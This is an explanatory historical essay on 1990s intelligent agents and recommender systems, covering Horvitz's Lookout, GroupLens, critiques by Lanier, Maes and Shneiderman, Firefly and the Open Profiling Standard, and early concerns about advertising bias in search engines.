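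Much of C comes from taking the user's attention. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when she is deep in another task. If this raises C from 0.6 to 0.8, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.8. If she is in a hurry and would lose more by doing the work herself, B rises and the threshold falls. But a person in a hurry may also be more annoyed by a wrong guess, so the net effect of hurry isn't obvious. A large screen lowers the threshold because the calendar is less likely to cover what she is looking at.

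The agent can also ask. A question usually annoys the user less than an unwanted action, but helps her less than doing the right thing. With the figures above, suppose that acting when she wants help and waiting when she doesn't each have a utility of 1, and that asking has a utility of 0.9 when she wants help and 0.8 when she doesn't. Lookout should then do nothing when p is below about 0.67, ask when it is between 0.67 and 0.8, and act when it is higher. These two thresholds serve the same purpose as Maes's "tell-me" and "do-it", but they follow from how much the user values each outcome.

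An agent could guess correctly what a user wanted and still interrupt at the wrong moment. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened their calendars, and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a limit. Lookout used this pattern to decide how long to wait before stepping in. If it asked a question and got no reply, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, again on the model of a butler who notices that his employer is too busy to answer.

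The utilities are the weak point. Lookout came with default values, and users could replace them or set the thresholds directly, but few people could say whether to rate the harm of an interruption at 0.6 or 0.3. The formula also treats each decision separately, as Konstan and colleagues did with Usenet articles, so it leaves out the cumulative effect of many small interruptions. Horvitz defined the utilities as values for the user, but the formula would also work with somebody else's. A company could add its own profit to B, and its agent would then interrupt more often.

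### From ratings to reading time

Rating an article also takes some of a reader's attention. In an early pilot test of GroupLens, people had to open a menu and a window to rate an article. By the 1996 trial, they needed only a single keystroke, yet more than half of those who signed up stopped rating actively within a couple of weeks. In busy newsgroups, users rated as few as 1% or 2% of the articles. Konstan and colleagues gathered from informal comments that people would have preferred not to think about the right rating.

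In terms of Horvitz's rule, the benefit of rating an article was small and came late. A new user had to rate several articles before she received any predictions, and many gave up before then. Rating also helped other people more than it helped her. Resnick and colleagues had anticipated this problem. They argued that readers had a reason to rate honestly, since false ratings would spoil their own predictions, but a stronger reason to wait until others had done the reading. Four people in a pilot test at the University of Minnesota had to drop a newsgroup about films because none of them was willing to read a quarter of it.

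Some researchers proposed paying people for ratings. Konstan and colleagues thought this might be unnecessary if the software could get the same information from what readers already did. It could record whether someone opened an article, how long they spent on it, and perhaps whether they printed, saved or answered it. Every reader would then supply data about every article they read, and new users would get useful predictions sooner. The 1994 version of GroupLens had already recorded reading times but did not use them in its predictions.

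There was some evidence that agents could use reading time to infer what interested a user. Masahiro Morita and Yoichi Shinoda, in *Information Filtering Based on User Behavior Analysis and Best Match Text Retrieval* (1994), had eight people read Usenet news for six weeks and rate the articles. The readers spent longer on articles that interested them, and an article's length had surprisingly little effect on reading time. But the group was small and had agreed to read everything in their newsgroups, so the result could easily have been peculiar to them.

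In the larger GroupLens test, Konstan and colleagues found that reading time was linked to ratings regardless of an article's length. In their initial studies, predictions based on reading time were nearly as accurate as predictions based on ratings. This finding mattered most in practice because it meant that a system could do without ratings and lose little accuracy. A second public trial, in which GroupLens would make full use of reading times, was already under way.

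They charted the average time readers spent on articles with each rating. Averages can differ clearly while individual cases overlap a great deal, so a single long visit may mean very little. For example, the reader may have stopped to answer the phone.

Mark Claypool and colleagues at Worcester Polytechnic Institute extended the idea to the web in *Implicit Interest Indicators* (2001). They built a browser that recorded mouse clicks, mouse movements, scrolling and the time spent on each page, and asked users to rate each page. More than 80 people used it to visit over 2,500 pages. Time and the amount of scrolling were both strongly related to the rating, but the number of mouse clicks did not help predict it.

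Also in 2001, however, Diane Kelly and Nicholas Belkin examined records of people using a search system to answer set questions, and found no significant difference between the time they spent on relevant and irrelevant documents. The difference in task probably explains the different result. A person reading news for pleasure can leave a dull article at once and linger over a good one, but someone looking for a fact may find it in a useful document within seconds, then spend a minute making sure that another document doesn't contain it. Reading time was therefore a sign of interest only in some circumstances, and a designer had to check whether they applied.

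No one had selected the material in these studies to hold people's attention. When a system does select items for that purpose, as YouTube's did from 2012, it can choose badly even if reading time correlates strongly with ratings. Suppose a newsgroup has 100 articles. For 95 of them, reading time perfectly predicts a reader's rating. She gives each rating from 1 to 5 to 19 articles, and spends 20 seconds on each article she rates 1, 30 on each she rates 2, 40 on each 3, 50 on each 4 and 60 on each 5. The other five articles infuriate her, and she reads each for 80 seconds and rates it 1.

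If a program shows her the five articles with the longest expected reading times, it will choose the five infuriating ones, even though the correlation between her reading time and her ratings over the whole newsgroup is 0.64. That is a very good signal by the standards of the 1990s, and a researcher might reasonably conclude from it that reading time could replace ratings. But the correlation describes all the articles, most of which are ordinary. The program picks from the extreme end, where exceptions that hardly affected the correlation can make up the entire selection.

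This example assumes that the articles stay the same. If writers learn that reading time decides who sees their work, they have a reason to write more articles that infuriate readers, and the correlation may fall. None of the early studies could have measured this effect, because Usenet writers in 1996 gained nothing when people spent longer reading their articles.

Selection also affects what a system can learn later. GroupLens users read and rated articles with high predictions more often than those with low ones. Konstan and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that people found the predictions useful, but the predictions also influenced which articles would produce new data. Resnick and colleagues had noticed that early ratings that are too low are less likely to be corrected than those that are too high. If the first few readers rate an article too highly, others will read it and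 bring the score down. If the first few rate it too low, the people who would have liked it may never open it, and the score stays low. Reading time has the same problem, since people spend no time on articles they never see.

They had also thought about how to test a prediction method without being misled in this way. Ratings of articles that one system had recommended were a biased sample for judging another, because people might have read and liked different articles if they had seen the other system's scores. For the next test, they planned to have every participant read and rate a complete set of articles, whatever the predictions were. This kind of test would show whether people valued the items they spent the longest reading. But it requires many explicit ratings, and the purpose of using reading time was to save people the work of rating.

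## Which problems did people foresee in the 1990s?

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, objected to the very idea of intelligent agents, and better predictions would not have satisfied him. He called the idea "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation* in July 1995. He repeated the argument in a *Wired* essay, *My Problem with Agents*, which probably dates from 1996, since it mentions the search engine AltaVista, which opened in December 1995. According to Lanier, Nicholas Negroponte thought it irresponsible of him to argue this in public. Most other critics were milder, and Pattie Maes herself gave one of the most specific warnings.

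### Outsiders who learn how the agent chooses

Lanier wrote in 1995 that if people saw the world through agents, advertising would become the art of controlling agents, by bribery, hacking or whatever else worked. In the *Wired* essay he predicted that advertising agencies would become "counter-agent agencies". They would find out how agents made their choices and design material to attract the agents, as flowers attract bees. People without this inside knowledge would attract no agents and become invisible. He worried more about agents that shopped for medicine or a child's education than about agents that picked singers.

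This could happen even to an agent that served only its user, because it would have to rely on descriptions that other people write. Information Lens had the same weakness on a small scale because it relied on senders to be honest.

Ratings are open to the same abuse. In their introduction to a special section on recommender systems in Communications of the ACM (March 1997), Resnick and Varian warned that if anyone can contribute recommendations, content owners may produce "mountains" of favourable ones for their own material and unfavourable ones for their competitors'.

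To see how this could work, suppose that in the earlier example Ben gives a new article 1 and Cal gives it 4. Their correlations with Ann are 0.8 and −1, so the system predicts that she would rate it 3 − 2.6/1.8, or about 1.6. The article's publisher then registers ten accounts that repeat Ann's four earlier ratings and give the new article 5. Each account has a correlation of 1 with her, so the prediction rises to 3 + 17.4/11.8, or about 4.5. The publisher might not know Ann's ratings, but it could copy the most common opinions and raise the article's predicted rating for many readers at once.

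GroupLens readers had a reason to rate honestly because they wanted good predictions, but that would not restrain such a publisher. The 1997 special section included an article by Christopher Avery and Richard Zeckhauser on the incentives for providing recommendations, so the field at least recognized the problem early. When Maes listed the main criticisms of agents that year, she did not mention manipulation by advertisers.

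Resnick and Varian raised both manipulation and privacy as concerns in the article that proposed the name "recommender systems", although they had in mind manipulation by people outside the system. Alexandru Mateescu therefore oversimplifies in a 4TU.Ethics and Technology essay on the name by writing that it reflected the optimism of the early web, before manipulation became a prominent concern.

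### People who simplify themselves

Lanier regarded advertisers as a practical problem. His main objection was that agents would change the people who used them.

Lanier argued that an agent's model of its user would be a cartoon, and that the user would then see a cartoon version of the world through it. The agent might detect her interest in Balinese ritual, infer that she was interested in travel, and offer her a travel game show. Lanier called such a model self-reinforcing. If the agent shows her only travel items, for example, she may well choose the best of them, and the agent will count her choice as evidence that its model was right.

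He then set out how a person comes to fit the cartoon, in five steps:

1. She defers to the program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. She starts to think of it as being like a person.
3. As a consequence, she starts to think of herself as being like the program.
4. She limits herself to the categories and procedures in the software, without realizing what she has lost.
5. If the software also contains a model of her, she unconsciously limits her behaviour to what fits the model.

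Lanier cited users of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, as evidence. He thought they contorted themselves to take simple notes and gave special emphasis to tasks that happened to fit into a database. This evidence is anecdotal, and it supports the fourth step much better than the third. People attribute personalities to their cars and pets without concluding that they are like cars or pets themselves.

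But Lanier's conclusion doesn't depend on the first three steps. In the *Wired* essay, he observed that many people already arrange their lives to look good in the crude databases that calculate credit ratings. They do this to get loans, which doesn't require mistaking the database for a person. He asked readers to imagine the same influence on their taste in books, surgeons and blind dates.

This makes it hard to interpret improvements in an agent's accuracy. Suppose an agent correctly predicts 60% of what a user chooses to read in its first month and 80% a year later. It may have learned more about her, or her reading may have become more like its profile of her, and we can't tell which from the percentages. Lanier made the same objection to the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by exchanging typed messages. The machine may pass because it has become smarter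 or because the judge has become less discerning. Of the 1990s arguments against agents, this one did the most to challenge the assumption that a user's wants stay the same.

Lanier also considered whether letting users edit what the agent does would solve the problem. He said this would satisfy him completely, but that the program would then no longer be an agent, because by his definition an agent conceals its profile of the user from her. Newt would hardly count as an agent by that definition, so the dispute was partly about what the word means. It was also about whether people would bother to inspect their profiles. Some of Newt's volunteers had found its choices inexplicable even though they could open theirs.

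Maes answered Lanier several times, including in a debate on the website HotWired. In 1997 she agreed that agents would make people less capable to some extent. Someone who never repairs her own car won't learn about cars, she argued, but she can call a mechanic and learn about something else. Maes also argued that using an agent didn't mean giving up all control. She was content to leave the details to the mechanic if the result was satisfactory and doing so saved her time.

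Maes went further in an interview with John Brockman of the website Edge, from about 1997. She said that delegation always carries some risk, and adapted Marshall McLuhan's remark that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation. Because of pocket calculators, for instance, people had lost the tricks they once used for mental arithmetic. Maes didn't mind losing the skill of checking whether there was milk in the fridge, but she thought people should be careful about delegating the choice of music or news.

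These are good answers to the concern that people lose skills by relying on agents, but they don't fully answer Lanier's objection. He feared that people would change their goals to suit the agent, whereas a driver who can't repair an engine still decides where she wants to go. Maes's exception for music and news suggests that she saw some of this difference.

### Control, understanding and responsibility

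Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982. In his 1997 paper *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he objected that people who promoted agents usually avoided the question of who was responsible for failures. He also objected that their designs rarely let users monitor the agent's performance and often gave them little information about the current user model.

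Shneiderman debated Maes in January 1997 at a conference on intelligent interfaces, and again in Atlanta that March. A magazine printed excerpts at the end of the year. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) shows that they disagreed less than its title suggests.

Shneiderman wanted to show people far more information and let them search it by eye. His group's FilmFinder displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity. A user could move a slider to exclude long films, and the display changed within a tenth of a second. When fewer than 25 films remained, their titles appeared. Another display showed 4,700 young offenders by age and the number of days they had waited for a decision on their treatment. Odd lines that looked like a bug in the program turned out to be drug arrests from a single day in one county. Shneiderman doubted that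 anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns a person might notice this way.

Maes liked these displays, but she pointed out that they relied on orderly databases and professional users. The web was unstructured and constantly changing, and many of the people she designed for used it for only a couple of hours a week. Some people would not want to do certain tasks themselves even with a perfect interface. Someone looking for a film might prefer a suggestion to a set of sliders. The two approaches could also work together. For example, an agent could highlight the parts of FilmFinder's display that its user would probably like.

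Maes and Shneiderman agreed on quite a lot. Shneiderman praised one of Maes's principles, "Make the user model available to the user", though he saw little sign of it in most agents. Both wanted explanations that users could understand. Maes also said that users had to be able to bypass the agent. Shneiderman conceded that adaptive methods such as collaborative filtering could be useful "below the table", provided that what the user saw and did stayed predictable. He compared this to a car, whose driver turns the key without thinking about how the engine adjusts to the temperature.

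The comparison with the engine works less well for a personalized news service. A driver loses little by not seeing the adjustments, because she and the car maker broadly agree on what an engine is for. In a news service, the hidden part decides what the user reads. The interface can be predictable even if the user can't tell how the articles were selected. Maes's company Firefly, formerly Agents, Inc., was already an example of this. Shneiderman searched its website for agents and found only an attractive page with things to click. Maes replied that the most successful agents were more or less invisible.

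Maes and Shneiderman differed more on responsibility. Maes thought people should answer for their agents because they had delegated the task, and she didn't see why agents raised a different problem from other software. Shneiderman held that either programmers or operators caused computer failures. An accident at the March debate illustrated the difficulty of assigning blame. Alan Wexelblat photographed the event with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which Maes had suggested was a kind of agent. Most of the pictures came out blurred because the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame, usually a poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera. He thought Wexelblat might share it, and perhaps the manufacturer too, for giving the user too little feedback.

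Wexelblat could at least see that the photographs were blurred, but a user whose agent leaves out an article she would have valued may never learn that anything went wrong. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist who wrote about design, proposed in *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997) that people should always be able to trace and undo what an agent had done for them. He expected users to want full reports at first and to find them annoying later, but still to want to be able to check, as people look through bank statements that seldom contain an error.

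Norman wrote mostly about the *feeling* of control, and Maes too said that users must never feel out of control. A company can make users feel in control with buttons that do little. In *User Autonomy* (1996), written for a workshop, the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set a more demanding standard. They defined autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. Their example was a colleague, Jim, who installed video-conferencing equipment in his office and found after the first call that neither the camera nor the microphone had an off switch. He taped an index card over the lens as a flap and sewed a felt bag for the microphone.

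The difficulty was that Jim's equipment worked very well. Researchers judged agents by their competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trustworthiness. In *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997) proposed adding autonomy to this list as an essential criterion, and also considered when limits on it might be justified. An agent could meet all the older criteria without supporting its user's autonomy. Their definition of autonomy, like the phrase "would endorse on reflection", is harder to apply when an agent has helped to form its user's desires.

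### When errors are cheap

An audience member asked both speakers about medical systems and cockpits, where a mistake can kill someone. Shneiderman thought that people in an emergency can do only what they have rehearsed, and that pilots switch off automatic systems they can't predict. Maes had deliberately worked on other problems. She didn't expect agents always to be right, so she chose tasks where a mistake did little harm, such as suggesting web pages.

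Her group did let agents handle small amounts of money. In Kasbah, an online marketplace the group had tested with 200 people, an agent could sell a second-hand CD for its owner. The owner might tell it to ask for $12, accept no less than $9, and wait until near the end of two months to lower the price. Because the owner set the minimum, a bad negotiation could cost them only a few dollars.

### Tunnel vision and the two newspapers

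In the interview with Brockman, Maes described what could happen if an agent decided exactly which articles its user should read. The agent would give the user more of what she liked, and the selection would narrow until she read only one type of story. Maes called this "tunnel vision" and said it could be dangerous.

Maes's group had built an agent that produced two versions of a personalized newspaper. The first showed users only the articles the agent expected them to like. The second kept the whole newspaper and highlighted those articles. Users of the second version would not miss a short item on an inside page about a subject they followed, but they would also see everything else and might come across something unexpected. Maes concluded that designers could solve the problem in the interface.

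This is an elegant solution for a newspaper, which a person can leaf through in half an hour, but it works less well for a collection too large to leaf through. AltaVista had indexed more than 33 million articles and web pages by May 1996, and any service that shows someone a few dozen of these has to leave out the rest. A busy reader may also look only at the highlighted articles, and then the second newspaper has much the same effect as the first. But the second newspaper still lets her decide each morning how far to rely on the agent.

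Maes described one reader and one agent, while Marshall Van Alstyne and Erik Brynjolfsson, two researchers at MIT's business school, asked what would happen to a whole society. They had completed a working paper by September 1996, and it won a prize at a conference that December. *Electronic Communities*, the expanded version (Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, 1997), contains a mathematical model of how the internet could either unite people or divide them into "cyberbalkans".

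The argument starts from a limit on how many people anyone can deal with. Technology had made it possible to reach people at any distance, but it had not increased how much anyone could read or how many people they could know. In the model, each person starts out knowing about one topic and learns about other people's topics through a fixed number of connections. When travel and communication are expensive, people connect with their neighbours, whatever those neighbours know about, but once distance no longer matters, they connect with the people they prefer.

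Two measures record the effect. One compares what two people know. It lists how much each knows about every topic and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists, which is 1 if their knowledge has the same proportions and 0 if they have no topic in common. The other measures how separate the communities are:

separation = 1 − the average, over all pairs of communities, of (members of both)² / (members of the first × members of the second)

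If everyone belongs to every community, each fraction is 1 and the separation is 0. If nobody belongs to more than one, the separation is 1. Suppose 12 people form three communities of eight members each, and each pair of communities shares four members. Each fraction is then 16/64, and the separation is 0.75.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson worked through a case with 12 people and three topics. When people connected locally, the average similarity of their knowledge was 0.77 and the separation was 0.35. When everyone could reach everyone else and chose people with the same interest, the similarity fell to 0.27 and the separation rose to 1. Of the 66 possible pairs among 12 people, the 18 that share a topic have a similarity of 1 and the rest have 0, so the average is 18/66, or 0.27.

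Even a weak preference for similar people can increase separation. In another example, each person had two connections and could reach everyone. The separation was 0.49 when people connected without regard to topic, 0.84 when they reserved one connection for someone like themselves, and 1 when they reserved both. Giving everyone more connections didn't reduce the separation if they used them to meet more people of the same kind.

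All of this depends on people's tastes being narrower than the mix of people around them. Someone with wide interests who lives in a uniform village will meet a greater variety of people online, so the same mathematics gives the opposite result. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson said this plainly and did not claim that the internet must divide people. They offered little evidence that the condition held. They cited a study of four leading economics journals, in which the share of papers with co-authors from different states or countries rose from 4.6% in the 1960s to 27.6% in the 1990s. That suggests that distance had become less of an obstacle, but it doesn't show that economists' interests had narrowed.

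Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson also considered how filtering could change people's tastes, whereas most designers of agents had assumed that wants exist beforehand and stay the same. A wine lover who can find exactly the right company may come to care only about fine burgundies, and a person with a casual interest in politics may become absorbed in a single cause. With perfect filtering, this narrowing would continue until each person had one topic left, though they noted that people might get bored and broaden their interests again.

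Such narrowing can be useful, because specialists who find each other can do better work. Oceanographers who conferred online, for example, published more papers. But some discoveries come from contact between fields, as when Fischer Black and Myron Scholes recognized their formula for pricing options as an equation for the transfer of heat. People have too little reason to seek such contact if most of the benefit goes to others.

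### Forecasts and near misses

The most precise forecasts described who would do what, and how. Lanier's account of counter-agent agencies closely fits the later business of search engine optimization, in which consultants study how search engines rank pages and adapt their clients' pages accordingly. Resnick and Varian's warning fits fake reviews just as well. In both cases the incentive was already visible, which probably made the forecast easier. The tunnel vision that Maes warned about also has a clear mechanism, but she described a risk that designers could avoid, and researchers could measure how often it occurred only after large recommender systems existed.

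Other texts look more prescient than they were. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's prediction resembles the "filter bubble", a term Eli Pariser popularized in 2011, but it was conditional. Lanier's claim that agents would make people lesser beings fits a talking assistant better than it fits social media. His five steps begin with a user who thinks that a program is smart and rather like a person, and few people think of a video feed that way.

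The critics were also wrong about some things. In 1997 Shneiderman said that natural-language interaction had not succeeded, that human-like interfaces were not the future of computing, and that speech would not become a generally usable tool. AI assistants now work mainly through conversation.

None of these writers described a company that would tune its own system to hold its users' attention. Someone else may have done so in the 1990s, but the best-known critics only came close. Brockman told Maes that most people would not have their own agents and would instead use one that belonged to a search engine company or a bookseller. He was right, and his point contradicted the assumption that users would control their agents. But the harms he then listed were junk mail, the sale of phone numbers and medical profiles, and government access to personal information. Maes replied that the information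 must belong to the user alone, and pointed to a proposed technical standard for this. Her answer dealt with who could see the data, but a company that had a customer's permission for every item could still use that customer's profile to keep them reading.

On 8 August 1998, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff wrote in *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities* (Rushkoff 1998) that capitalism, working through technology, tends to pull people towards whatever behaviour offers the "fattest bottom line". This comes close to predicting the pursuit of engagement, but it is broad enough to cover almost everything else a company might do. Rushkoff did not say which behaviour would be profitable or how the software would encourage it.

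Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson described the problem most concretely. They observed that other people might filter a person's information without her knowledge or consent. *The New York Times* was about to deliver customized news, and an inventor had patented software for personalizing advertisements on cable television. Senders could choose individual words to catch a person's interest and get past her filters. In this account, senders compete for her attention, but the filters still serve her interests.

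The main idea these writers lacked was that one company could both run the agent and sell advertisers access to its users. Television networks already did something similar, since they chose programmes to attract an audience and sold that audience to advertisers. Lanier even predicted that agents would do to the web what commercials had done to television, but he pictured advertisers as outsiders trying to influence the agent.

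## Who came to own the agents and the data about their users?

The MIT Media Lab usually left it to big companies to turn its research into products. None was ready to do this with Pattie Maes's work on recommendations, so she and a team of students started their own company. First called Agents, Inc. and later Firefly, it opened its website in October 1995. Johnson's *Intelligent Agent* follows the company from Maes's laboratory to its sale in 1998. Firefly was an early test of whether an agent could answer to its user and also support a business.

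### Firefly looks for someone to pay

Visitors to Firefly rated music, as they had on its forerunner Ringo, and received recommendations. The company then added profile pages, messages and groups. Maes recalls that several couples who met through the site got married.

Marketers saw another use for the profiles. In a *BusinessWeek* article that Johnson quotes, they hoped that Firefly's agents would predict what customers wanted next. A personal sales pitch might then cost a tenth as much as traditional direct marketing. The History of the Web's *The Website That Predicted AI* (2024) reprints part of a 1997 news story in which a record company learns from an agent's data that someone likes Latin jazz and sends her an advertisement for a new Tito Puente album. Some users would welcome such advertisements, but the record company would also have reason to advertise albums they wouldn't enjoy.

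Firefly had trouble selling its application and could not attract enough users, according to The History of the Web. Nicholls's *Firefly Ships 3.1 Family of Products* (1998) reports that by February 1998 the company was selling a suite of products to businesses that wanted to personalize their online shops. Analysts doubted that Firefly could continue without a lot of new cash, according to Internet News' *Microsoft to Acquire Firefly* (1998).

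Johnson mainly blames the lack of the advertising model that later supported Facebook and Twitter. Web advertising already existed, though. Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, Stanford doctoral students who were building Google, described advertising as the predominant business model for commercial search engines (Brin and Page, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, 1998). Firefly probably lacked a large enough audience, or advertisers who would pay extra for detailed profiles.

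Microsoft agreed to buy Firefly in April 1998. The price was about $40 million in stock, according to strategy+business' *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs*. Microsoft's announcement (1998) presents Firefly as a privacy company whose technology "puts users in control of their personal information". The announcement hardly mentions recommendations. Microsoft mainly wanted Firefly Passport, which stored users' personal data and let them decide which sites could have it.

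Eleven months later, Microsoft's *MSN Announces Strategy to Become the Web’s Premier Marketplace* (1999) offered businesses its own Passport as a way to increase their revenue from advertising and sales. Microsoft also told site operators that Passport would "improve targeted marketing to customers". The two announcements don't strictly contradict each other, since a user in control of her data may choose to share it with marketers. But Microsoft addressed the second to businesses it hoped to win as customers.

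Microsoft closed the Firefly site in August 1999. Tech Monitor reported that use of the site had been dwindling and that Microsoft had already moved Firefly's technology and engineers into the Passport project.

### A profile that stays with the user

Firefly had meanwhile helped design a way for people to keep their own profiles. In May 1997 it announced the Open Profiling Standard (OPS) with Netscape, which made a leading web browser, and Verisign, which certified identities online. The plan would save users from entering the same details at every site and let sites track the demographics of their visitors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Net Leaders to Propose Privacy Standard* (1997).

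The technical proposal came from Hensley, Metral and colleagues (1997), in *Proposal for an Open Profiling Standard*. Three of its five authors worked at Firefly, including Upendra Shardanand, who had tested Ringo's algorithms with Maes. An exchange between a user and a local news site would work like this:

1. The user enters her details once, and software such as her browser stores them on her own computer.
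2. The site sends a request that identifies it and lists the fields it wants, such as her postal code.
3. The request gives the intended use of each field in a code that software can read, and in ordinary language for her. It also marks each field as required or optional, and may include an auditor's assurance about how the site handles data.
4. She consents or refuses, or lets the software decide by rules she has set.
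5. If she refuses an optional field, the software sends the others. If she refuses a required one, it sends nothing. Either way, the site can't tell whether she refused or had never entered the information.

This was the proposed standard that Maes cited in answer to John Brockman's objection that companies would run most people's agents. Brockman had asked whether it was naive to expect users to control their own information. "No it isn't," Maes replied, and described OPS as "cookies done in the right way". (A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, usually to recognize her when she returns.)

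The proposal gave users less control than this suggests. A user had sole control over who received information she had created herself. But a company could also write to her profile, in a section under its own name, and she and the company had equal control over who could read that section. For example, if a bookshop recorded that she liked historical novels, she could refuse to share this with a rival shop, but the bookshop could also stop her from sharing it.

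OPS also governed only what a site requested from the profile. A bookshop could record which books it sold a user and which pages she viewed on its site without requesting anything. And once it had received her postal code, only its promise, backed by auditors or the law, would stop it from using the code for something else. Hensley and colleagues acknowledged that their technical framework could only partly achieve its goals, and that business practices and social structures would have to achieve the rest.

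Netscape submitted OPS to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Its *Submission request to W3C* asked for a working group to turn the proposal into an official recommendation and said that Netscape expected to contribute a full-time engineer. W3C combined OPS with a broader project, the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), and Microsoft (1997) promised to support the result in its products. Internet Explorer 4.0 included a partial version. Microsoft's documentation for *Profile Assistant* explains that sites could ask to read a user's profile but could not add to it.

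The final P3P standard did not include the profile exchange. Lorrie Cranor, who worked on P3P, explains why in *The Role of Privacy Advocates and Data Protection Authorities in the Design* (Cranor, 2002). Some participants wanted P3P to control all transfers of personal data. Others were reluctant to link a privacy tool to one that made it easier to hand over data. W3C's management decided to include data transfer, and the working groups redesigned it several times before removing it for what Cranor calls "a combination of policy and technical reasons".

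*Promises, Promises, Promises* (Oram, 2000) points to implementation difficulties, and perhaps to reports that commercial sites didn't want the mechanism because they already had their own ways of collecting data. A patent dispute with a company called Intermind also delayed P3P for a year. According to a W3C slide, lawyers concluded in October 1999 that P3P carried no risk of infringement because it included neither negotiation nor data transfer. Removing these features was therefore convenient, but that doesn't prove the patent was the reason.

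By October 2000, P3P gave sites a way to state their privacy policies but included no mechanism for transferring data (W3C, 2000). A browser could compare a site's policy with its user's preferences and warn her or block a cookie, but the site kept whatever it had learned about her.

Advertising companies were by then building profiles that users had never filled in. Oram explains that DoubleClick supplied advertisements to many websites, and each advertisement could place a DoubleClick cookie in a visitor's browser even if she didn't click on it. When she later opened another site with DoubleClick advertisements, her browser sent the cookie back, so DoubleClick could record the sites she had visited. DoubleClick also bought Abacus Direct, which had a huge customer database, but gave up its plan to combine the two sets of records after a public outcry, a lawsuit and government investigations.

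More than twenty years later, Maes told Johnson that much of the group's work had been to "model people and collect data". She said they had seen this as a way to help people and had been "a little bit naive" about how others would use it in the long run.

### An agent for the buyer

BargainFinder, which Andersen Consulting launched in 1995, was much closer to the original idea of an agent. A shopper named a music album, and the program looked up its price at several online shops and listed the results. It didn't need a detailed user model, because it relied on the assumption that anyone who wanted the album would like to pay less for it.

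Several of the shops blocked the agent's requests, and a similar dispute has since arisen over AI assistants. A shop that spent money on reviews or good service had reason to dislike a list that showed only prices. But it was not clear that blocking was in every shop's interest. If one shop had the lowest price for every album, it would gain customers and all the others would lose them. If different shops were cheapest for different albums, each could gain some sales and lose others. Many sellers seem to have cooperated with a similar agent for computer products.

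Such programs spread despite resistance from merchants. Kephart and Greenwald (2001) wrote that scores had appeared since BargainFinder and that they could query several dozen sellers within seconds. One popular program, mySimon, covered groceries, clothing and toys, and could sort offers by price or by the merchant's reputation.

Even these agents belonged to companies rather than to the shoppers who used them. In October 1997 the search company Excite bought Netbot, which made a shopping agent called Jango. After the sale of Firefly, Maes co-founded Frictionless Commerce, whose software compared products by warranty and delivery time as well as price. Its first customers included the web portal Lycos and an online bank, according to strategy+business. Shoppers could benefit from these comparisons, but Lycos paid for the software and could decide whether to keep offering it.

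### Why recommendations moved to company servers

Barnes & Noble signed an exclusive agreement to use Firefly's collaborative filtering on its website. This spurred Amazon to find its own partner, and it chose Net Perceptions, which members of the GroupLens team had founded. By 2000, most good retail sites and portals used some form of the technique, according to strategy+business. Firefly had hoped to carry a person's taste profile from one site to another, but each site controlled its own recommendations, so a customer who left Amazon for Barnes & Noble had to build a new profile.

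These deals are documented, but there is less direct evidence of why companies preferred to keep the user models for themselves. Several reasons are plausible given how the systems worked.

Collaborative filtering needs other people's ratings. An average user in the GroupLens trial contributed only 0.4% of the ratings, which would have been almost useless on their own. Agents on people's home computers could have exchanged ratings directly, as Maes had imagined, but each agent would have had to find suitable partners and reveal its user's tastes to them, whereas a company with a central database could compare all users at once.

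The company also had the catalogue. A bookshop, for example, had records of its stock and each customer's purchases, so it could recommend books without asking customers to install anything or transfer a profile.

Brin and Page used about 55 gigabytes for Google's indexes and related data on 24 million web pages, and thought that with better compression a good search engine might fit on the 7-gigabyte drive of a new PC. Collecting the pages was harder than storing them. The download took roughly nine days, partly because disks filled up and the system stopped, and someone would have had to keep repeating it as the web changed.

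Brin and Page considered search systems that divided the indexing among many computers, and conceded that these would often be "the most efficient and elegant technical solution". But people were difficult to persuade to adopt them, because setting up so many installations took too much administration. Anyone trying to put a recommendation agent in every home would also have faced this difficulty.

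A shop that ran its own recommender system could also choose recommendations that earned it more money. Suppose a reader has a 10% chance of buying one recommended book, which earns the shop $2, and a 9% chance of buying another, which earns it $6. An agent that considered only her likely interest would recommend the first. But the shop expects to earn 20 cents from recommending the first and 54 cents from recommending the second, so it has a reason to recommend the second. It could do so without telling her, whether or not any shop in the 1990s did. The difference might be harmless if she would enjoy both books, and a shop that recommended too many bad ones would lose her as a customer.

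### Search results and paying advertisers

Brin and Page had already seen this kind of conflict in search engines. In an appendix to their 1998 paper, they predicted that engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype returned a study of the dangers of talking on the phone while driving as one of the top results for "cellular phone". They thought this result would be hard to justify to advertisers on a search engine that sold phone ads.

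Brin and Page also described a major search engine that did not return an airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search. Brin and Page did not show that the search engine had left the page out on purpose, but they argued that a better search engine would have made the advertisement unnecessary and might have lost the revenue from it.

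Suppose, for example, that the engine earns 50 cents per click on the advertisement. If the home page is the first result, 10 of every 100 searchers click the advertisement, and the engine earns $5. If the page is missing, 60 of them click it, and the engine earns $30. Leaving the page out is profitable unless it drives away searchers whose future visits are worth more than $25. Competition can therefore protect users only if they notice that the results are poor. Brin and Page thought that even experts found it very difficult to evaluate search engines. An engine could slightly raise the ranking of friendly companies and lower that of competitors, and hardly anyone would be able to tell.

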